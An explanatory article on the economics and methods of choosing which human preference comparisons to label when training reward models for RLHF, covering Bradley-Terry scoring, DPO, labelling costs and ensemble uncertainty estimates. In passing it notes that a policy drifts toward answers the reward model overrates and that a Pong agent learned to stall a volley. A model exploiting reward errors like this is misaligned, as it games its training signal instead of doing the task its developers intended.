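# The economics of asking humans where a reward model is least certain

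## Reward models, human comparisons and the choice of what to label

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a language model's answers. Developers train it on human judgments. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Each pick is one comparison (or label), and a labelling budget pays for these comparisons. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, the language model that the public ends up using. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

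Pairs of answers cost almost nothing to generate, but annotators must be paid, so a developer always has far more pairs than it can afford to have judged. The simplest way to choose among them is uniform sampling, which gives every pair the same chance of being picked. Uncertainty-guided selection instead spends the money on the pairs where the reward model is least certain, to avoid paying for judgments the developer could have predicted. It has had mixed results on human comparisons.

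### How comparisons train a policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts (ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons), and the team trained the reward model to predict their choices. No human took part in the last step, in which the policy answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards answers that scored well. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

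In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons rather than more example answers: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer also doesn't have to be correct, only better than the one beside it.

To get from picks to scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then the sigmoid of the difference:

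P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 2.5 and response B scores 1.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

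Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A label changes the model more when the model considered it less likely. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked and the annotator picks A, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.27. If the annotator picks B, the magnitude is 0.73, in the opposite direction. A label that confirms a near-certain prediction therefore changes the model very little, which is the intuition behind choosing carefully what to label.

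In the third step of the pipeline, the policy learns from the reward model's scores alone, so training will pull it towards any kind of answer that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers add a penalty: the policy maximises its reward minus β times its divergence from the model it started as, where β is a constant that the developer sets. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the sort of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

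The paper's own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Under that penalised objective, the best possible policy has a known formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward of an answer. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference, so the comparisons can train the policy directly, with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. DPO matched or beat the older pipeline in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

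DPO relies on the same human comparisons, so the budget problem remains and may even get worse. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, judge that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when the main concern is getting the most out of each label.

### Many candidates, few labels

InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts. Sampling ten answers to each would give 45 pairs per prompt, or about 1.5 million candidate comparisons in total. A budget of 30,000 labels would cover 2% of them.

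Active learning is the general name for letting the model under training influence which 2% that is. It runs as a loop:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons labelled so far.
2. Score every candidate comparison with a selection rule (the technical literature says acquisition function), for instance by how uncertain the reward model is about the outcome.
3. Send the highest-scoring candidates to annotators.
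4. Add the new labels, retrain, and go round again until the money runs out.

Uniform sampling replaces the second step with a random draw. It is cheaper to run because nobody has to score a million candidates or retrain between batches, and a developer can order every label at once. The loop is also slower in commercial practice than in a laboratory. Lambert describes vendors who deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, which allows about six rounds.

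### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Least certain" can refer to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with two questions that both have the possible answers "head" and "tail". The first is how a coin will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because no amount of study will remove it. The second is what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. You may be just as unsure of the answer, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle it.

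Comparisons involve both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among annotators, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. A reward model might give 50% to a pair of jokes because annotators split evenly over them, and further labels will only confirm the split. It might also give 50% to a pair of answers about tax law because it has seen hardly any tax questions, in which case a few labels could change the prediction a lot. The Bradley-Terry probability is the same in both cases, so a rule that selects predictions near 50% will spend part of the budget on the jokes. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) object to a popular rule that averages the entropy of the predictions (entropy is highest at 50%), because it favours the pairs whose outcome is most random, which are also the hardest for a person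 to answer. The common remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use their disagreement to measure the epistemic uncertainty.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse and has caused confusion. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) objects more sharply to the idea that more data always removes epistemic uncertainty. Young's proof uses a toy world with two kinds of input. Labels for the first kind are coin flips, and labels for the second kind all equal a single hidden bit. All the training data come from the first kind, so adding more of it leaves the uncertainty about the hidden bit unchanged, even though one label of the second kind would remove it.

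A selection rule can only rank the candidates in its pool, so if the pool contains no medical questions, no ranking of it will teach the reward model to score medical answers. Disagreement within an ensemble may not reveal the gap either. Young also proves that in some training regimes the members' disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change.

### From news headlines to Atari

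The loop is much older than reward models. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called it uncertainty sampling and tried it on newswire headlines at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They wanted classifiers that could recognise a subject such as savings bonds or Burma, and the subjects were rare, from 0.07% to 0.5% of headlines. That wrecks random sampling. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class and the money covers 500 labels, the sample will usually contain no member of the class at all. So they gave each classifier three known members to start from. Then, 249 times over, they labelled four headlines whose estimated probability of membership lay closest to 50%, and retrained. (The labels came from the newswire's own keywords, so no annotator sat waiting.)

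Classifiers trained on 999 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling were usually as good as ones trained on all 319,463 headlines. Random sampling mostly needed 100,000 or more labels to do as well, and in some cases 500 times as many as uncertainty sampling. This ratio is the label efficiency factor, the number of labels needed under uniform sampling divided by the number needed under a selection rule for the same result.

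There is some reason to doubt the factor of 500. On six of the ten subjects, training on the 999 headlines gave better results than training on the full set. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their classifier made poor use of large samples, which makes the small sample look better by comparison. No method worked on one subject, and three unrepresentative starting examples could delay progress considerably. They also noted that a sample chosen for its difficulty is no longer random, so it can't straightforwardly be used to measure how good the classifier has become or to decide when to stop paying for labels.

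Lewis and Gale's saving probably also depended heavily on how rare their target categories were. Comparisons differ because every pair of answers has a likely winner or is a near tie, so even a random batch contains something to learn from. The closest analogue is a rare kind of bad answer, but uncertainty sampling will find it only if the reward model is uncertain about it. Lewis and Gale's classifiers were given three examples of the rare category at the start.

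Their method measured uncertainty with a single classifier. Query by committee, an alternative from 1992, drew two classifiers that both fitted the labels so far and selected the cases on which they disagreed for labelling. In theory its error fell exponentially with the number of labels, but the proof assumed noise-free labels, and human preferences are noisy.

The use of disagreement nonetheless carried over to human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true score. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The team trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and allowed for a 10% chance that an annotator had answered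 at random. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance. If the models put the chance that a person would prefer the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, that pair would be chosen before one that all three put at 50%, although the average is the same.

The system as a whole worked well for its time. On the simulated robotics tasks, it performed nearly as well with 700 human labels as agents trained on the true reward. It also trained a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 labels, which took a person less than an hour to provide. On Atari games, it used 5,500 labels and the results were less consistent.

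None of this shows that the choice of questions helped. Christiano and colleagues tested that directly by replacing their rule with random questions, using simulated annotators and averaging over five runs on the robots and three on Atari. They reported that the rule, which they called "a crude approximation", made performance worse in some tasks, but they kept it as their default. With so few runs and only three ensemble members, the test was weak evidence either way. The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. Agents whose labels all came from the start of training did badly, because the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley over and over.

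A year later, a team with several of the same members dropped the rule. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that they would ideally choose clips by uncertainty, but that the ensemble had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed the reward model's updates. Results in simulated control have not changed much since. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size needed, but uniform sampling recovered most of the achievable performance, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more. That test used an entropy rule, the type that Kaufmann and colleagues distrust, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles. Across the wider literature, they find that uncertainty-based rules often beat random choice, and they consider it an open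 question which rule suits which problem.

Whether a selection rule is worth using depends on what a label costs and how many labels the rule saves. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour and the computing for a run cost about $25, so halving the number of labels would have saved $18. Comparing two long answers from a language model takes more time and skill, so the balance of costs may be different. We also can't infer from the results on headlines or Atari how many labels a selection rule would save on such answers.

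Selecting pairs by ensemble variance can miss errors that all the members share. If all three members of an ensemble give 95% probability to the wrong answer, their variance is zero, so the pair goes to the back of the queue in every round. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a label that contradicts a 95% prediction produces a gradient about twenty times as large as one that confirms it. Uniform sampling would at least give that pair the same chance of being labeled as any other.

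## What a human comparison costs

The Atari labels that Christiano and colleagues priced cost less than a cent each. A comparison between two long answers from a modern language model probably costs between $15 and several hundred dollars, because it takes minutes rather than seconds, the annotator may be a physicist or a lawyer, and a vendor adds its margin. Developers also tend to buy several labels for the same pair and then discard some of the pairs.

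The figure that matters for a budget is therefore the price of one usable comparison, meaning a pair whose verdict ends up in the training data:

price = (hourly pay × hours per label × labels per pair) ÷ ((1 − vendor margin) × share of pairs kept) + staff cost per usable comparison

Hourly pay is the easiest of these inputs to find, because recruiters have to put it in their adverts. Most of the others need some guesswork.

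### Hourly pay

In 2023, public estimates of pay for annotation work ranged from about $1 to $50 an hour, as Kandpal and Raffel note in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025). The highest rates have since risen well above that. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts in condensed matter physics could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. These rates come from particular adverts, which don't show how common such work is or how steadily contractors can get it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026).

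Average pay is lower, and possibly lower than the vendors' own averages suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI developers, listed average pay of $86 an hour on its website. EconoTimes put the average at $110 for October. But in *When you go from $2 million a month*, a May post on Mercor's engineering blog, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) wrote that the company paid out over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That comes to about $470 per contractor per week, or four to five and a half hours of work at those rates. Fortune describes some contractors working 10 hours a week and others working 40 or more. If contractors averaged only 10 hours, average pay would be about $47 an hour.

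That is close to the median on the open market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live listing drawn from the job boards of dozens of platforms, showed a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026, from 3,262 advertised rates. But rates vary enormously. In law, medicine and finance, for roles open to US residents, the median was $300 at one platform (Surge AI) and $24 at another (Volga Partners), according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The gap means that experts have no single going rate. It doesn't mean that one buyer pays twelve times as much as another for identical work, because categories this broad must mix quite different jobs.

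### Minutes, repeat labels and rejects

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is a good guide to what a modern comparison involves, because the company released both the data and a description of the procedure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers average 1,695 characters and the conversations leading up to them average 2,638. The conversation and both answers therefore total about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The annotator then picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and writes a sentence or two to justify the choice. NVIDIA also encouraged annotators to check facts on the internet. Six minutes per label would therefore be quick, and someone who has to run code or follow a derivation could easily need half an hour.

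NVIDIA wanted three to five independent annotators to grade every pair. It kept the three grades that agreed best and averaged them. It dropped the pair if any annotator thought neither answer was valid, or if those three grades lay more than two points apart. When training their reward models, Wang and colleagues also left out the pairs whose averages rounded to a tie. NVIDIA therefore paid for at least three labels, and sometimes five, to get at most one usable comparison.

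These filters produce clean data. Agreement between annotators was 0.89 (quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. But the filters probably discard close calls most often, so a selection rule that favors hard pairs will raise the price of each usable comparison.

### The vendor's share

Few developers hire annotators directly, so part of what most of them spend goes to an intermediary. Mercor, one such intermediary, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

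Gross revenue is what customers pay Mercor, and most of it goes to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds. That would leave Mercor around $205 million of the $614 million, from which it still has to pay its employees and other costs. As a rough check, the payout figure of $2 million a day on Mercor's blog comes to about $360 million over six months, compared with the $410 million that a two-thirds share implies.

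If a customer pays $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an annotator, the vendor's margin is one third. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 46%, the customer would pay $1.85 per dollar of wages. Mercor attributes part of the expected rise to a change in what it sells, so the markup on plain annotation may not grow that much. Mercor specialises in experts, and other vendors' margins could differ.

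### Two worked examples

The table shows the estimated cost of a usable comparison by a general annotator and by an expert. Only the expert's hourly pay and the vendor's margin come from reported figures; everything else is an assumption. In both examples, the developer pays the vendor $500,000 and also uses 400 hours of its own staff time, at $100 an hour, to write instructions and check batches.

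| | General annotator | Expert | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $25 | $110 | Assumed; Mercor's October average in EconoTimes |
| Minutes per label | 6 | 30 | Assumed |
| Pay per label | $2.50 | $55.00 | Calculated |
| Price per label with a one-third vendor margin | $3.75 | $82.50 | Margin from 茄子 |
| Price per pair with three labels | $11.25 | $247.50 | Number of labels assumed |
| Price per usable comparison if 80% of pairs survive | $14.06 | $309.38 | Survival rate assumed |
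| Staff time per usable comparison | $1.13 | $24.75 | Assumed |
| Total | $15.19 | $334.13 | Calculated |
| Usable comparisons for $500,000 | about 35,600 | about 1,600 | Calculated |

Before staff time, the expert comparison costs 22 times as much as the general one. The expert's wage is 4.4 times as high and the comparison takes 5 times as long, so the extra time raises the cost slightly more than the higher wage does. At the attorney's $400 an hour, the same half-hour comparison would cost over $1,100 before staff time.

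The number of labels per pair is the easiest input for a developer to change. Collecting one label instead of three cuts the cost of a general comparison from about $14 to under $5, so the same contract covers three times as many pairs. The results are noisier, though, because one careless annotator can then decide the verdict on a pair.

Halving the number of labels would save $250,000 on either of these contracts, if the developer could really buy half as much.

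### Why weekly batches slow the loop down

The contract makes it hard to buy only half as much data. The six weekly batches that Lambert describes cost about $500,000 in a typical small deal. Vendors are short of good annotators and give priority to customers with big budgets and famous names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Developers must book annotators weeks ahead in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding. Vendors schedule their workforce the way AI labs schedule time on their computing clusters, and a developer can't always postpone data collection.

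In the first weeks of the contract, the developer and the vendor calibrate by finding out what the instructions left unclear, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of these early batches. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. Sometimes it isn't, and the team collects labels in the last weeks of the contract on answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never makes it into a final model.

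Uncertainty-guided selection works best when the reward model learns from each answer before it picks the next question. Lewis and Gale's classifier retrained after every four labels. The general contract in the table covers about 44,000 pairs in weekly batches of about 7,400, and the same version of the reward model has to pick every pair in a batch. If it is unsure about tax law, it will rank tax questions near the top, and the batch may include a thousand of them. The first hundred labels might have been enough to resolve that uncertainty, but the developer will already have ordered the other nine hundred.

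There is also a lag. If the developer needs a few days to check a batch, retrain the reward model and score the candidates again, then the labels from week one arrive too late to shape the order for week two. They first influence week three. Only four of the six batches can then benefit from anything the reward model has learned during the contract, and the earliest of those rely on the calibration labels, which are the least trustworthy ones. (A developer with an older reward model can use it to choose the first two batches, but that model knows nothing about how the new policy answers.)

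Advance booking also limits selection. A developer that has booked programmers might learn in week three that the reward model is far less certain about organic chemistry than about Python. It can still choose the best Python questions for the programmers, but it can't move the money to chemistry until the next contract.

Needing fewer labels therefore does not necessarily save money. A developer that has enough labels by week four has probably already committed to paying for weeks five and six. Within a contract, a good selection rule mostly improves the reward model for the same bill. It lowers the bill only if the developer trusts the rule enough to order fewer labels at the start, or if the vendor agrees to smaller, more frequent deliveries.

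### How many comparisons developers buy

Few figures have been disclosed, and the largest is old. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported more than one million human comparisons, collected in 14 stages. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs and involved over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The three grades kept for each pair add up to at least 121,000 labels, not counting outliers and rejected pairs.

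A dataset of that size would cost about $570,000 at the general annotator's price in the table. The actual cost may well have been higher, because more than half of the pairs were in science, code or languages other than English, for which NVIDIA set stricter hiring requirements. For example, science annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject, and code annotators needed work experience as software engineers.

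Outsiders can't work out how many human comparisons went into the leading commercial models, let alone how many a better selection rule would have saved. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Data vendors' default terms also often forbid customers to release what they make from the data.

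### Comparisons are now a smaller part of the human-data bill

In 2026, AI developers spend much of their budget for human work on things other than comparisons. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, traces the change through the experience of a Mercor vice-president. Early contractors marked stop signs in photographs, and later ones picked the best of several answers. After that, people with doctorates wrote out solutions and set marking criteria. Vendors now sell packages that combine a task, a simulated workplace where the model can attempt it, and a way to check the result. In one such package, the model might have to arrange a business trip using a mock mailbox, calendar and booking system.

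For work that a program can't check, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to one task. 硅星人 reports that some rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have over a hundred. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for this sort of work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The article follows a copywriter who lost her job to ChatGPT and then found work at Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped without warning two days after she started and never resumed.

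Rubrics are appealing because they can be reused. A comparison covers only two answers, but once an expert has written a rubric, an AI model can apply it to every answer the policy gives to that task. Four hours of an expert's time at $110 an hour would cost the developer $660 with the same one-third margin, about as much as two of the expert comparisons in the table. The rubric becomes better value the more often the policy practises the task. Rubrics are less helpful where quality is a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot are hard to reduce to a checklist.

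Vendors price this work much as they price labels, starting from the expert's usual pay and the time the job takes. 硅星人 heard quotes in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450) for a single record of how a user behaved in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a workplace task. Customers have started to measure the effect of a batch by training models with and without it, and some have blacklisted vendors whose data was poor. A developer who already runs that test on each batch could use it to compare a batch chosen by uncertainty with one chosen at random.

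The share of the total that still goes to comparisons is not public. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Neither this figure nor Mercor's revenue is broken down by type of work, so neither measures the market for comparisons, and multiplying them by a label efficiency factor would not give a valid industry-wide saving.

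### Human data against computing

In the best-known comparison of human labour with computing costs, Kandpal and Raffel estimated that paying people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For GPT-4 the ratio was 300. Developers took nearly all of that text from the internet for free, so the ratios don't measure what they spent on human labour.

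Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their estimate of the cost of writing low. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a trillion words cost about $2 billion. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, although the actual investment in its 15th edition was $32 million. Kandpal and Raffel make a serious case about what AI companies owe to writers, but it has no bearing on what those companies actually spend on feedback.

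Spending on feedback looks small beside the cost of a big training run. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, so a $500,000 contract would have been about 1% of a $50 million run. Training costs were doubling every nine months at the time, but spending on people has grown very fast too. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the company's annualised gross revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $3 billion in October 2026, though some of that must be business won from rivals. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment firm's blog post, repeats an estimate from *Time* that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. That figure is plausible given Mercor's growth, but it is second-hand and covers every kind of human data.

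Whether to choose comparisons by uncertainty depends on the cost of scoring the candidates, a much smaller computing bill, rather than on any of these ratios. Suppose a rented processor costs $3 an hour and a modest reward model running on it scores ten pairs a second. Scoring a million candidate pairs would then take about 28 hours and cost about $83. Using an ensemble of five separate models would cost about $420, a little more than one usable comparison from the expert in the table.

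## How a reward model's uncertainty is measured

Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble of five separate models takes a lot of compute, since a developer has to train and run all five. Any reward model already gives a probability for each comparison, and using that as the measure takes no extra compute. Most of the methods between these two try to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute.

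### The predicted probability

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a prediction near 50% marks a comparison as uncertain. The prediction is only worth using if it is calibrated, meaning that when the model gives an 80% chance that annotators prefer an answer, they prefer it about 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If a model predicts 80% on half the comparisons and gets 70% of them right, and predicts 60% on the other half and gets 58% right, the gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points, so its expected calibration error is 6 percentage points.

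Reward models differ widely on this measure. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% after rescaling its score differences with two constants fitted on half of the test data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.72% for a baseline with 32 billion parameters and 5.18% for its own best model of that size. The two papers used different test sets, and the second grouped scores into broad tiers, so their figures aren't comparable, but a developer can get this error down to a few percent.

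A well-calibrated probability can still be useless for choosing what to label. If the order of the two answers is random, a model that gives 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for choosing which pair to label. A calibrated probability also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To separate them, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, have the network predict two people's labels at once. Suppose a network gives a drawing an even chance of being labelled a rabbit or a duck. If the drawing is ambiguous, the four combinations (rabbit-rabbit, rabbit-duck, duck-rabbit and duck-duck) should each get 25%. If everyone would agree and the network just lacks data, rabbit-rabbit and duck-duck should get 50% each, because the first label would settle the second.

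An ordinary network can only multiply its separate predictions together, so it assigns a 25% probability to each combination in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, it needs a way to represent several possible answers to the same question.

### Ensembles of whole models

An ensemble does this directly. If half the members give the rabbit 95% and the other half give it 5%, the average is 50%, but every member gives a high probability that the two labels match. To build an ensemble for a reward model, a developer copies a pretrained language model several times, gives each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tunes each copy on its own resample of the labels. The variance of the members' predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, as it was on Atari.

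Computing the variance from the scores instead of the probabilities can overstate how much the members disagree. One member may score two answers 2.5 and 1.5 while another scores them 102.5 and 101.5. Both prefer the first answer by the same margin, which is all that matters for the comparison, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 71. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, handles this by adding a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, a step it says many developers overlook.

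The storage and training compute an ensemble needs grow in proportion to the number of reward models in it. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), one reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma took up 9.34 GB, and ten took up roughly 90 GB.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether such an ensemble could reduce the number of labels needed for human comparisons of text. The researchers used a pool of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled all of them, so the researchers could hide the labels and reveal them one at a time. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that a selection rule ranked highest. They continued until the 417-million-parameter reward model had been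 trained on 4,096 labels.

One rule chose the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, another chose the one with the highest variance across the ensemble, and a third followed the scores of a randomly picked ensemble member. Over five training runs, none of the three significantly beat random choice. Stopping at 1,024 labels made no difference, nor did testing the reward model on summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on.

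The experiment probably left little room for any rule to perform well. Even with the full set of labels, a reward model of this size agreed with annotators only about 62% of the time, give or take 3 points, and guessing would have scored 50%. Gleave and Irving also note that the pool contained only pairs that somebody had already chosen to collect. Newly generated pairs might have been more informative, so a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning.

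A null result like this has at least three possible explanations. The uncertainty estimates could be poor, the rules could use them badly, or all the comparisons could be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to test the estimates separately from the rules. They trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions to simulate an annotator, so they knew the true probability behind every label. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) between its prediction and the true probability. They then checked whether the comparisons on which its members disagreed most also had the largest errors.

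Disagreement among the ensemble's members correlated only weakly with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving note that 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% of the variance in error.

As a rough calculation, suppose that uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, and that a developer always labels the most uncertain of 16 comparisons. With a correlation of 0.36, the chosen comparison's error will on average be at about the 68th percentile, compared with the 50th for a random pick and the 94th for a perfect measure. With a correlation of 0.25, it will be at about the 63rd, so training 14 times as many models raises the average by only five percentiles.

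Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike. All of them started from one pretrained model and differed only in their random final layers and resampled labels, and fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't change a model much. But a reward model can learn from so few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, so making the members more diverse tends to make them less label-efficient. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, and guessed from the trend in their results that thousands of members might also be enough, but either would be very expensive for a method meant to save money on annotators.

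They didn't test this diagnosis, but later evidence fits it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles benefit more from differences introduced before the fine-tuning on comparisons than from differences introduced during it. (They also prove that disagreement can't reveal an error that all members share.)

### Small heads with random priors

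An ensemble with thousands of members is practical if the members share almost all their weights. Most of a reward model is its backbone, the pretrained language model that turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The head that turns the embedding into a score is tiny by comparison. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten heads sharing a single Gemma backbone had 20,480 trainable weights in total and fit into the same 9.34 GB as one reward model.

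Sharing a backbone looks like a step in the wrong direction, because it makes the heads even more alike than Gleave and Irving's ensemble members. Heads that learn from the same labels through the same embeddings may soon agree about everything, including kinds of question that no annotator has seen. Resampling the labels doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose annotators have picked the longer answer in every comparison so far. Every resample will show the same pattern, so every head can learn that longer is better, and nothing in the data will make them disagree about whether this holds for tax law. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that resampling has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data.

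One solution is to give each ensemble member a second network, called a prior network, with random weights that never change. The member's output is the sum of the prior network's output and a trainable network's output. In reward models, the trainable network is called a differential network because it learns the difference between the prior network's output and the output that would fit the labels.

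An example with two heads shows how labels reduce disagreement. On a pair of Python answers, the first head's prior network favours answer A by 2 points and the second head's favours answer B by 1 point. Annotators have labelled many similar pairs, and their choices imply that A should lead by 1. Training therefore pushes the first differential network to −1 and the second to +2, and the two sums agree at +1. On a pair of tax answers, the prior networks also disagree, but there are no labels to correct the disagreement. If the differential networks learned little from the Python pairs that applies to tax, the sums still disagree.

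A network built this way is one kind of epistemic neural network. Such a network takes an index in addition to its usual input, and how much its output varies with the index represents its epistemic uncertainty. Here, the index specifies which head to use.

Google DeepMind has built two generations of ensembles for reward models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) put ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano backbone. In place of separate prior networks, it used a penalty that pulled each head back towards its random starting weights, which has a similar effect. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used 100 prior networks and 100 differential networks on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, plus one ordinary head that supplies the reward for training the policy. After each batch of 64 comparisons, training updates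 the ordinary head and the backbone first, then holds the backbone fixed while updating each differential network on the same batch.

These additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. The backbone needs to process each answer only once, regardless of the number of heads. Scoring a million pairs on the rented processor from the previous section would therefore cost perhaps $87, compared with $83 for a single model and about $8,300 for 100 separate models.

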